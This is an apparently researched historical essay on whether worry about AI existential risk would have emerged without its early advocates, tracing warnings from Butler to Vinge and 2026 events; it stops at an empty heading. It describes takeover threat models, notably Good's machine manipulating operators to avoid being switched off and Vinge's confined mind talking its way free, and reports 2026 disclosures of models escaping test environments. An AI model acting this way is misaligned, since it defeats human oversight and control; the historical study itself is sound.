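# Would concern about AI existential risk have emerged without its early advocates?

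## What exactly is being asked?

Concern about existential risk from artificial intelligence is the worry that machines far more capable than people could wipe out humanity or permanently take control of its future. Novelists and essayists explored the idea in the nineteenth century, and a few scientists took it up soon after the first computers were built. The subject has had its own researchers, institutes and funding only since about 2000. Most accounts place two people near the start of this period: Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI researcher, and Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford.

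People disagree about how far the early advocates were responsible for the concern. One view is that they and the online communities around them created it, and that without them the world would have built advanced AI with hardly any thought for the danger. Another is that the mathematician Alan Turing, the founder of cybernetics Norbert Wiener and the statistician I. J. Good had all seen the danger by the 1960s, and that somebody was bound to raise it again.

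### The terms and the people

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second includes outcomes that people survive, such as a world in which machines hold all the power and people can never take it back.

A superintelligence is a machine intellect far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Good called it an "ultraintelligent machine" in a 1965 paper that explains why it would matter so much. Because designing machines is a mental task, a machine that beat every human at every mental task would design better machines than humans can. Those machines would design better ones again, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called this runaway growth an "intelligence explosion". He ended the passage by saying that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile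 enough to tell them how to control it. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) reproduces the passage in full.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. This is hard because a system can satisfy an instruction in a way nobody wanted. Burden et al. give the example of a machine told to solve world hunger that kills people when they become hungry. The makers of a weak machine can notice and fix such a mistake, but they might not get the chance with a superintelligence, since it could outthink anyone who tried to switch it off.

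The "early advocates" are Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the organisations, mailing lists and forums around them, from roughly 2000 to 2014. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000 and, according to Kleske (2026) in *Rationalists*, started a mailing list for discussing superintelligence the next year. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The circle was tiny for most of that time. Katja Grace, an AI risk researcher who spent several months with its Californian members in 2009, recalls in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* that there seemed to be about twenty of them in the South Bay, south of San Francisco, with many more commenting on the relevant blogs. The 2014 cut-off is convenient because researchers and funders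 arrived in numbers after Bostrom's book, which makes it much harder to tell advocates from people simply working in AI.

### Concern in late 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He wrote on X that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and said the company did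 not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence earlier that month, before Coxon's posts. In a Quinnipiac University poll at the end of September, 38% of the Americans polled were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) cites the combined figure of 73%. In November more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners, signed a statement on the risks Anthropic was taking, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter of the organisation that led the statement.

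The 73% comes from a broad question, and it is easy to agree that something "could potentially" happen. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that 52% worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% more about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Only the fear of autonomous agents is close to what the early advocates wrote about. So the poll shows that a large majority takes AI seriously as a threat to survival, and that perhaps a third is thinking mainly of the advocates' version of the threat.

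It is also unclear how much of this alarm was due to the advocates. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that Jan Leike's nearly identical post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. He thinks it was mostly the audience that had changed, as most Americans were hostile to new data centres by September 2026, and he allows that part of the surge may have been people copying one another. That summer, both OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed that their models broke out of test environments and got into real computer systems. None of this required the early advocates. But the people who raised the alarm used the advocates' vocabulary, and Hubinger had been a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute before joining Anthropic.

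A popular suspicion would make the whole question moot, namely that AI companies made the danger up to advertise their products. Philip Ball, a science writer, comes close to it in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, which blames the industry for imposing the story, though Ball grants that the industry was drawing on a long cultural history and cites Bostrom's book as an earlier warning. As a claim about origins it fails on dates. Grace was arguing with worried people in California in 2009. DeepMind dates from 2010, OpenAI from 2015 and Anthropic from 2021. Companies may still find the story useful, and a reader's comment under Grace's post makes exactly that distinction between inventing a worry and using it. (Coxon at least had little to gain at Anthropic. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still holds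 equity in OpenAI.)

### Idea, argument and field

"Would the concern have emerged anyway?" runs together three things that could each have emerged or not.

The idea is simply that AI may destroy humanity. The argument is a detailed case for why a capable machine might become dangerous even if nobody designed it to be, and why the obvious remedies fail. The field is the people and institutions working on the problem, with salaries, conferences and students. Mass concern of the 2026 kind is the same idea held by many more people.

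We can already rule out "never" for the idea, because Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, warned of the possible "physical extinction of the human race" in a 1993 essay, seven years before Yudkowsky's institute was founded. The answer is less clear for the argument. Burden et al. treat nearly everything before 2000 as speculation and say more rigorous reasoning, with tools from decision theory, began with Yudkowsky and Bostrom. That is a judgement about quality, and it doesn't settle whether somebody else was about to do the same work. The field seems the most dependent of the three on its early advocates. Thirty-five years passed between Good's paper and the first institute devoted to superintelligence, so the idea can evidently be in print for a long time without anyone making a career of it.

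"Without them" is just as loose, since it can mean that the concern would never have emerged, or that it would have emerged later or in a different form. Suppose a woman moves to a village, campaigns for a pedestrian crossing outside the bakery, and gets it in 2010. Without her, the council would have built one in 2013, when the new school opened, and would have put it outside the school. The village would have had a crossing either way, but its location was contingent on her. An outcome is contingent on particular people or events if it would have been missing or very different without them. The three years are the counterfactual delay, which is how much later something would have happened if a given person or group had been absent.

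How much a delay matters depends on what happens in the meantime. If a town builds a pedestrian crossing three years late, the delay matters little as long as no car hits anyone before then. A field of AI safety that started ten or fifteen years late would have started when AI systems were much more capable. For someone who thinks dangerous systems are only a few years away, a long enough delay is as bad as the field never starting.

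The answer also depends on which people are removed from history. Removing only Yudkowsky is a weak test, because Bostrom would still be in Oxford writing about superintelligence. Removing everyone who might ever have made the argument guarantees the answer "never". The informative test is to remove the early advocates as a group and keep everything else, including the computers, the novels, Good's paper, and the people who in fact learned of the worry from the advocates but might have come to it some other way. However, Kleske traces the intellectual ancestry of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind to the movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. If that is even half right, a history without the advocates would also have different AI companies and possibly slower progress, so the events that frightened people in 2026 might have come later.

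### Three grades of independence

The best evidence on whether the concern would have emerged without its early advocates comes from people who reached it independently. Some of these cases are stronger evidence than others.

| Grade | What the person had met before worrying | What the case is evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| Had read the advocates | Yudkowsky, Bostrom or their circle, in print or in person | The advocates could persuade people |
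| Shared only the common background | Science fiction, Good, Vinge | The background was enough to produce the worry |
| Own reasoning | Nothing that supplied the worry ready-made | Thinking about the machines is enough to produce it |

Grace belongs in the top row. She had read about Yudkowsky's plans online by 2008 and tried to contact him for a better explanation. In 2009 she was still not very convinced that AI was the most important thing to work on, but she stayed with the worried people in California for a few months and argued about it with them a lot. She joined the institute properly in 2014. Her case is also a reason for caution about the lower rows. She was interested enough to seek the advocates out and was still doubtful a year later, so a paragraph by Good or a film about robots may not have moved many people to action.

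To show that the worry could have emerged without the advocates, it is enough that someone reached it from shared background. Good's work would still have existed without Yudkowsky and Bostrom, so anyone who got to the worry from Good alone could have done so in their absence. Cases where someone reached the worry through their own reasoning bear on a harder question, whether it would have emerged even if Good had never written. They matter here mainly because they are stronger evidence, since cases that rest on shared background are often not independent of one another. Vinge's essay, for example, draws heavily on Good.

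People who became concerned later are harder to sort into these grades. By the late 2010s, nearly everyone in AI had probably heard some version of the advocates' case, including those who would eventually have thought of it on their own. A shortage of people who reached the idea independently after 2014 is therefore weak evidence that it is hard to reach, and most of the evidence has to come from earlier cases. Memory is also a problem, because people seldom record where they first came across an idea.

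### The answers on offer

One answer is that others would have made the case at about the same time, because science fiction, Good's paper and ever faster computers could have led any thoughtful person to the same worry.

The opposing answer is that the field would not exist without a founder odd enough to devote a career to the problem, since many clever people knew the same books and did nothing.

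An intermediate view is that the concern would have emerged later and in another form. On this view, progress in AI would eventually have frightened the people building it, but they would have had different priorities, used different words and perhaps made worse arguments.

IAI's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a short profile, gives the bluntest form of the founder answer, crediting him with having "founded the field of AI Safety". Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, is nearer the middle view. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), he calls it inevitable that more people would take AI safety seriously as the technology grew stronger, but says nobody could know beforehand which set of views they would latch onto. He wrote this two days after Coxon's post, when it was easy to see the growing concern as inevitable. In *evalu's shortform*, the forum user evalu can easily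 imagine a world that picks up AI safety without the early advocates, but where the passionate, smart people stick to whatever spreads well and are too panicked to think carefully. Evalu admires the advocates, and the scenario is hard to check.

Some of this can be checked, though. If the ideas of the time were enough to produce the worry, a fair number of people should have reached it from that shared background or their own reasoning around the same time as Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and some of them should have made a full argument rather than a passing remark. If the concern depended on a founder, such people should be scarce, or should have written their warning and gone back to other work. If the concern would have emerged anyway but later, the people who reached it independently should be concentrated in the years when AI began to work well, and their fears should differ from those of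 the advocates. Research on how often more than one person independently makes the same scientific discovery gives a rough idea of what to expect before looking at individual cases.

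## Who warned that machines might take control before the 1970s, and did they reach the idea separately?

By 1970 about a dozen writers had warned that machines might one day rule or destroy people. None of them could have read Yudkowsky or Bostrom, so each shows that a person can come to this worry without the early advocates. But if eleven of them took the idea from the twelfth, only one reached it independently, so it matters who had read whom.

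### Butler and Čapek

Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, sent "Darwin among the Machines" to a Christchurch newspaper in 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. He treated machines as a kind of creature that evolves with human help. People keep and improve the designs that work and look after the machines, much as they do with horses, and each generation is more capable and better at regulating itself. He thought that eventually "we shall find ourselves the inferior race", and he recommended destroying every machine immediately. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, starts with this letter.

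Butler knew steam engines and clocks, but no machine that could think. He describes a slow takeover to which people half consent, and he doesn't explain what a machine might want. It is hard to tell how far he was joking, but he kept the theme in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a country has destroyed its machines out of the same fear.

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which opened in Prague in 1921 and introduced the word "robot", a company mass-produces artificial workers out of synthetic flesh. People come to rely on them for labour and then as soldiers, and the robots rise up and kill everyone except one man. Čapek's subject was industrial labour, and the uprising is a slave revolt that begins after a scientist at the factory makes the robots more like people. The robots can't design better robots, and by the end they can't even make new ones, because one of the characters has burnt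 the formula.

### Turing on the radio

Turing moved the idea from workers and engines to computers. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme The '51 Society, he argued against the common view that nobody can make a machine that thinks for them. He proposed a machine that learns from experience. He thought that if this worked, the machines would soon leave human beings behind, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he said, and he finished the sentence by referring to *Erewhon*.

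Turing gives the warning in one paragraph, without saying what the machines would do once they had control or what anyone should do about it beforehand. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another talk from 1951 in which he considered one precaution, that people might keep the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". Even then, he thought, we would feel greatly humbled as a species. These passages are about humiliation and loss of control, not human extinction.

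### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good had been the chief statistician in Turing's wartime codebreaking team. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, described a mechanism that Turing's talk had lacked. Good wrote that once people build a good enough machine, they can have it design a better one, and an "explosion" will then occur. The machines will take over all the problems of science and technology, and the result could be a Utopia or "the extermination of the human race". He thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", but he didn't say how to do that.

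The famous version is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963, according to a note of his that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces. Broken into steps, the argument runs:

1. Suppose that someone builds an ultraintelligent machine, which by definition beats people at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
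3. So this machine can design better machines than people can. People designed the machine itself, so it can presumably improve on its own design.
4. The improved machine is a better designer again, and can repeat the step.
5. The result is an intelligence explosion.
6. People therefore need no further inventions of their own, as long as the first machine is docile enough to explain how they can control it.

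Steps 1 to 4 are hard to fault if someone can build the first machine, but the move from step 4 to step 5 is weaker. If the first machine scores 100 on some scale of intelligence, its successor gains 10 points, and each later gain is half the previous one, then every machine is better than the one before but none reaches 120. Each round of design might also take longer than the last. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but an explosion requires large and fast gains, and the steps alone don't establish how large or fast the gains would be.

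Nothing in the first five steps is hostile to people either. The danger arises only from the proviso about docility, and Good did not write the 1965 paper mainly as a warning. In its opening line, the first quote in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he says that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

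Turing had mentioned the obvious precaution of switching off the power. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, explained why this may not work. The machine could recommend who should operate it, and recommend paying them well. It could pick older men, who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs, and then replace them with robots. It could have its critics ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and later jailed or executed if necessary. A sensible manager might well accept the first few recommendations, so people may see no reason to cut the power until the machine has made that impossible. Good concluded that people should keep an eye on the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians.

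He assumed the machine would want to stay on. Muehlhauser's timeline also quotes a passage in which Good is calm about the worst case. He reasoned that if unconscious machines replaced humanity, the result would be a "zombie world" with a value of zero, which he thought was better than the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery. The same paper called for an association to deal with the dangers.

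### Wiener's badly stated purpose

Norbert Wiener warned about machines without assuming an intelligence explosion. In December 1959, the same year as Good's report, he lectured in Chicago to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The lecture became a *Science* article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), which began with machines that already existed. An IBM checkers program could learn from past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play and training it could beat the person who wrote it. People could in principle work out afterwards why it had made a given move, but a machine works so much faster than a person that the explanation may arrive long after it has finished the job.

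Wiener then asked what happens if a machine is given the wrong goal. Suppose a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity. The owner may be bankrupted by bottles nobody will buy before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In Wiener's other example, a machine built to fight a nuclear war would have to be trained on war games, because enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for scoring the games differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the country. Wiener compared these cases to old stories in which magic does exactly what someone asked for. In "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory.

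He concluded that if people use a machine they can't interfere with once it has started, because it acts too fast and irrevocably, they need to be sure they have given it the purpose they really desire, and not "a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener's argument, unlike Good's, does not depend on machines designing better machines. It would still apply if engineers had stopped improving machines in 1960 and put the existing ones in charge of more things, because a missile system that carries out a bad instruction quickly enough is dangerous even if it is stupid. Wiener expected the human brain to stay ahead of machines at some level for a long time.

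Good and Wiener also implicitly disagreed about where the difficulty lies. In his 1959 report, Good devotes a single sentence to giving the machines the right aim, which he treats as the important thing. For Wiener, the whole problem is that people don't know how to state their aims. Good's machine also manoeuvres to stop people from switching it off, while Wiener's doesn't, but its operators don't find out in time that they should.

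Wiener gave no method for checking that a purpose is the right one, and he ended by asking scientists to use their imagination about where new powers might lead. He also gave a second, older warning, that an intelligent slave is hard to keep obedient: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." Here he returned to Butler, whose predicted catastrophe he thought was coming nearer as machines improved.

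### Arthur Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces a long extract. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from these by following the programmer's rules. He argued that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

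Wiener had already answered part of this. His article opens by rejecting the idea that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone put it in, and it uses Samuel's own program as a counterexample. Samuel had written the rules by which the program improved its play, but he lost to it because he could not foresee the moves it would find by following them.

The bigger problem with Samuel's reply is that most of Wiener's examples don't require a machine with a will. The bottle factory and the war machine both do what they were told. Wiener saw the danger in what Samuel called "subsidiary intentions", since a programmer can write the main instruction and still fail to see what follows from it. The reply works better against Wiener's passage about slaves, which does suggest a machine with wishes of its own, something no machine had in 1960. It also had a practical point, that if every fault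 is the programmer's, careful programming might be the cure. That is reasonable advice for a program whose rules one person wrote, but it doesn't apply well to modern AI systems, which learn most of their behaviour from data.

Samuel never changed his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), a comment on one of Wiener's earlier papers, he says that Wiener developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that these fears turned out largely unjustified. This was a fair verdict on the first two decades, since nothing Wiener feared had happened by then. But the machines of 1981 were still very weak, and much of Wiener's argument was about what happens as machines get faster and people trust them with more.

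### Who had read or met whom

Nearly everyone who gave this warning knew Butler's work. Turing mentioned Butler's *Erewhon* on the radio, and Wiener's article mentions Butler's predictions more than once. So neither came up with the idea of machine rule independently, but both gave reasons for expecting it that Butler couldn't have had, because he had never seen a machine learn.

Turing and Good worked together during the war at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. The mathematicians Max Newman and Peter Hilton, regular members of the radio panel, also worked with Turing there. Good was therefore part of a small group who had known one another for years when he went from the idea of machines that overtake people to the idea of machines that design better machines, and it would be odd to say that he and Turing came to the worry separately.

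The mathematician John von Neumann is a less certain influence on Good. In lectures in 1948 and 1949, he argued that automata, meaning self-operating machines, have a threshold of complexity. A machine below it can only build machines simpler than itself, while one above it can build more complex machines, in a process that "can become explosive". Good described something very similar ten years later. He could have read the 1948 lecture, which was published in 1951 but doesn't use the word "explosive". The 1949 lectures weren't published until 1966, so he would have had to hear about them from someone. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch wrote a similar passage in *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots* (McCulloch 1952), which describes a machine that builds copies of itself and, because it can learn, could build better-adapted ones. Both men described most of Good's mechanism, but neither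 gave a warning in these passages, and apparently neither found it alarming.

Wiener knew most of these people. He and von Neumann went to the same cybernetics conferences, which McCulloch chaired, and he had talked with Turing in England in 1947. But in 1949, two years before Turing's radio talks, he wrote an essay, unpublished at the time, warning that any independence people give to a learning machine is also "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes" (Markoff 2013). In 1952, however, as Samuel liked to point out, he wrote that machines were too simple to have a will of their own and that their dangers were only those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings". By the end of the decade he was alarmed again. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper report of his concerns with the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil". In an interview,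 U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he blamed the danger on intellectual laziness.

Almost anyone could also have met the idea in fiction. Good complained in 1965 that people so rarely made his point "outside of science fiction", and added that it is sometimes worth taking science fiction seriously. This is as close as he came to saying where he got the worry. People in computing knew the stories too. Ascher (1962) surveyed them in *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, published in the trade magazine *Computers and Automation*. Burck (1964), in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, described the fear of machines destroying their makers as one that had always haunted people, citing the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster.

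Some of these stories contained the arguments as well as the idea. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots ordered to serve people and guard them from harm obey so thoroughly that they interfere in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. The story illustrates the problem of a badly stated purpose thirteen years before Wiener's article, with machines powerful enough to enforce that purpose.

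Other writers argued, in more detail than Good or Wiener did, that competition between countries would force them to hand control to machines. In Stanisław Lem's novel *The Investigation* (1959), a character predicts that both sides in an arms race will build ever larger electronic strategists, and that parliaments will have to be abolished because debating the machines' demands would give the other side a lead. Maxwell Cade made much the same argument in 1966 as a forecast. He argued that a country would either surrender control to its machine by giving it all the information it needed or make it less useful by withholding some, but that any country that refused to build one would lose to a country that did. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus*, published the same year, a computer built in the American–Soviet arms race takes over the planet.

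Lem lived in Poland, but he had read Wiener's book *Cybernetics* closely, which weakens the case that he reached the idea independently. He had little influence in the West. *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* says that his main non-fiction book on future technology, *Summa Technologiae*, received little attention and had no full English translation until 2014.

By the mid-1960s the general fear of machines was so widespread that tracing it from person to person is pointless. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, quotes a comic poem of 1961 in which thinking machines may "make mincemeat of Wieners". But most of the alarm Hong describes was about unemployment, nuclear weapons and people becoming cogs in large organisations. The idea that machines themselves might take over was one part of it, and appeared mostly in films and novels.

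### How many arrivals are left

The table uses the three grades of independence from the previous section. The lowest grade, for people who had read the advocates, does not apply because no one could have read them before 1970.

| Writer | What the writer had already met | What the writer added | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | Darwin | The idea that machines could replace people as the dominant species | Own reasoning |
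| Čapek, 1921 | Old tales of artificial creatures that turn on their makers | Extermination by mass-produced workers | Common background |
| Williamson, 1947 | Robot stories | Harm from robots that obey too well | Common background |
| Wiener, 1949–1960 | Butler, folk tales, talks with Turing | A badly stated purpose, carried out too fast to stop | Common background, but with his own argument |
| Turing, 1951 | Butler | Learning machines that soon outstrip people | Common background |
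| Good, 1959–1970 | Turing, science fiction, perhaps von Neumann | The intelligence explosion, and why the off switch may fail | Common background, but with his own argument |
| Lem, 1959; Cade and Jones, 1966 | Wiener in Lem's case, and probably much of the above for the others | An arms race that forces the handover | Common background |

Only Butler seems to have reached the idea without first encountering it elsewhere. The other cases are still evidence about a world without Yudkowsky and Bostrom, since people there could also have read *Erewhon*.

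Even so, people who got the worry from one another should be counted together. That puts Good with Turing, and Williamson and Jones with Čapek, since they joined an existing tradition of robot stories. Lem and Cade don't count separately because they worked with ideas already in circulation. That leaves about four independent origins in a century: Butler, Čapek, Wiener, and Turing with Good. There would be three if Wiener and Turing passed the worry between them in 1947, but this seems unlikely because their arguments have so little in common.

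Two of the four warnings came from people who worked on computing or automatic control, within about fifteen years of the first electronic computers. That is a high rate for such a small group. But von Neumann, McCulloch and Samuel understood the same machines as well as anyone, and there is little sign that they feared a takeover. Lists of early warnings tend to hide this because they omit people who thought about intelligent machines and weren't worried.

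### A timeline from inside the movement

The best-known list of this kind is Muehlhauser's. When he posted it in March 2012 he was running the Singularity Institute, the organisation Yudkowsky had founded. It covers 1863 to 1993, and he concluded that the ideas had not sprung up all at once "in the minds of a Few Great Men" but had grown over decades as they passed from person to person. Since his own institute had the most to gain from a story in which its founder came up with everything, this is more believable from him than it would be from a rival. (The incentive is not entirely one-sided. A small organisation that many academics considered eccentric could also use some respectable ancestors.)

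When a commenter asked whether the history was worth the effort, Muehlhauser replied that it could reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and help people estimate how often others reach conclusions about AI risk independently. His timeline is better for the first purpose than the second. A long chain of contributors who influenced one another can show that there was no single founder, yet include very few people who reached the idea independently. The timeline also has no entry for Wiener, who is probably the most independent of the scientists. Another commenter accused Muehlhauser of cherry-picking by leaving out all the clever people who doubted that machines would take over. Muehlhauser asked for criticisms from before 1993 to add, and the commenter answered that nobody bothers to criticise an idea before it becomes popular. That is partly right, though Samuel had criticised this one in *Science*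 in 1960.

Muehlhauser labels old passages with terms that Bostrom and Yudkowsky coined much later, which can make the passages seem closer to the later ideas than they are. For example, he treats a 1977 novel in which a computer worm fakes its own death as an early case of Bostrom's "treacherous turn". The worm's behavior does resemble Bostrom's idea, but a plot twist in a thriller is not a general argument that capable machines will behave this way.

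Muehlhauser also said he had hoped to find a good idea in the old literature that he hadn't met elsewhere, and had found none. The advocates could have picked up these ideas by reading, but they probably worked out at least one for themselves. In 1970, before most of them were born, Good published the idea that a superintelligence could talk its way past its operators. Hardly anyone seems to have cited his paper for its discussion of superintelligence before 2012, and by then the advocates had been making the same argument for years.

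## Why did no research field form between 1970 and 2000?

In the 1970 paper that explained how a machine might protect its own power supply, Good also called for an association to consider the possibility of an ultraintelligent machine. He wrote that even if the chance of one arriving soon was small, its effects would be so enormous that it was "not too early to entertain the possibility" (quoted in Muehlhauser, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed "the implications and the safeguards" by 1980. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many old AI forecasts to their original sources, found that Good then expected the machine around 1994, give or take ten years. His timetable therefore left at least four years to act on the discussion's conclusions.

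Nobody started the association, and thirty years passed before Yudkowsky founded his institute. Anyone who thinks the worry was already circulating and bound to produce a research field has to explain that gap.

Where Good published his appeal may be part of the explanation. It appeared in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*, where few AI researchers would have looked, in an article that also covered thirteen generations of computers and a scheme for "press-button peace". But his 1965 paper did reach AI researchers, and in 1972 some of them met to discuss the dangers.

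### Ten men at Lake Como

Donald Michie, who ran the machine intelligence department at the University of Edinburgh, had been a close friend of Good's at Bletchley Park. He spent almost two years arranging for the Rockefeller Foundation to host a conference on the dangers of intelligent machines. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, reconstructs the episode from archives. Ten men met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como in June 1972. All were AI or computing researchers except Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a banker whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor". They included John McCarthy, who had organised the 1956 workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. Michie put Good's 1965 paper on the reading list, but not Wiener's article, which contains much more about what could go wrong.

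The group readily identified risks, listing a loss of control because people would no longer understand complex systems, computer aids for "political megalomaniacs", and "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence". Michie also asked them, in a questionnaire on the first day and again on the last, whether the risk of an ultimate takeover by machines was significant.

They then did nothing. McCarthy said it was "too early to speculate", and they all signed a statement that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. Powell calls this disingenuous, since the group had just spent days speculating, and attributes it partly to worry about money. The British government had already asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI research, and the report he was preparing would recommend moving funds away from work like Michie's. In April 1971 Michie had described the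 conference purely in terms of threats, but the group's eventual report listed benefits and risks in roughly equal numbers. The timing fits Powell's explanation, though some of the participants may have sincerely believed it was too early.

Michie kept trying. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study with the same group, although Balfour warned him that the others showed little support. He tried to hold a second conference on the Greek island of Spetses in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he failed to find enough money or participants. He raised the subject at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977, and at some point before 1984 he proposed an undergraduate course on it.

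A 1972 poll suggests that many computer scientists took the danger seriously. Michie published the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, about half of those who answered the question on takeover called the risk "negligible". Most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Little is known about how the 67 were chosen or how many skipped the question. Still, if close to half of the experts sampled saw a substantial risk, the idea had already spread well beyond Good and his friends, but that was not enough for a field to form.

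### What the later warnings asked for

The idea also stayed in print. In 1974 the engineer Julius Lukasiewicz wrote that human survival might depend on building an ultraintelligent machine early, or that the machine might take over and make people redundant. The first claim is nearly Good's opening line, so Lukasiewicz hardly reached the idea independently. He proposed no action. He thought a merely intelligent person was unlikely to predict what such a machine would do, but he found the temptation to speculate irresistible.

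Good returned to the subject in 1982. Designing an ethical machine seems to require solving problems that philosophers had failed to solve in 2,500 years, and he couldn't rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it for the answers. This reversed the order of his 1970 plan, in which people would discuss the safeguards before the machine arrived.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, accepted in his book *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", but he recommended building them anyway. He argued that an unstoppable virus or an asteroid would strike sooner or later, and that only a large, fast-growing and competent culture would survive for long. He meant the survival of the culture, which machines could carry on without us. He saw the machines as humanity's children, as the book's title suggests, and someone who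 sees them that way has much less reason to organise against being replaced by them.

Vinge was more frightened. He presented the essay that became *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He used "singularity" for the point at which technology creates minds greater than ours, beyond which human affairs become impossible to foresee. He argued that locking such a mind up would not work. If you were confined to your house by captors who thought a million times more slowly than you, you could surely, over some years of your own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. Vinge thought that competition made the singularity unavoidable, but that people still had "the freedom to establish initial conditions", some of which would be less hostile to them than others. He also favoured using computers to make people smarter, as an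 alternative to building separate minds. A research institute could have been founded to study those initial conditions, but he didn't set one up.

The first people to turn the worry into a technical problem were not much concerned with superintelligence. Weld and Etzioni (1994) subtitled *The First Law of Robotics* "a call to arms". They drew on Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots must put human safety above obedience. In one of their examples, a robot fills a pothole as ordered but leaves a steamroller in the middle of a busy highway. In another, a program told to free up disk space deletes irreplaceable files. Six months earlier, Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, had also asked what Asimov's laws implied for information technology.

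Their remedy was to give the machine a list of conditions it must not upset. A plan satisfies the constraint "don't disturb C" if everything covered by C that is true when the machine receives its order is still true after each of its actions. The machine doesn't have to repair what was already wrong, so no two such constraints can conflict. A weaker kind of constraint, "restore", lets the machine upset a condition temporarily if it holds again by the end, and doesn't apply if the order itself requires the condition to be broken.

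Before the machine adds an action to its plan, it checks each of the action's effects against the list. For example, if it may not delete files without a backup and is considering deleting a paper, it can either save a copy first or keep the paper and look for another way to free up space. This takes little extra computation, which mattered a great deal in 1994.

Weld and Etzioni assumed that the machine has complete and correct knowledge of its starting point and that nothing else changes the world while it works. They acknowledged that these assumptions were unrealistic. A harder problem is that somebody has to write the list of things to protect. The father in "The Monkey's Paw" would have needed to put his son on it before wishing for £200. This was Wiener's problem, and Weld and Etzioni, who worked in mainstream AI, had rediscovered a small, practical version of it. But their stated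 fear was that society would reject autonomous software unless someone made it safe, and they did not discuss machines taking over.

### Testing the explanations

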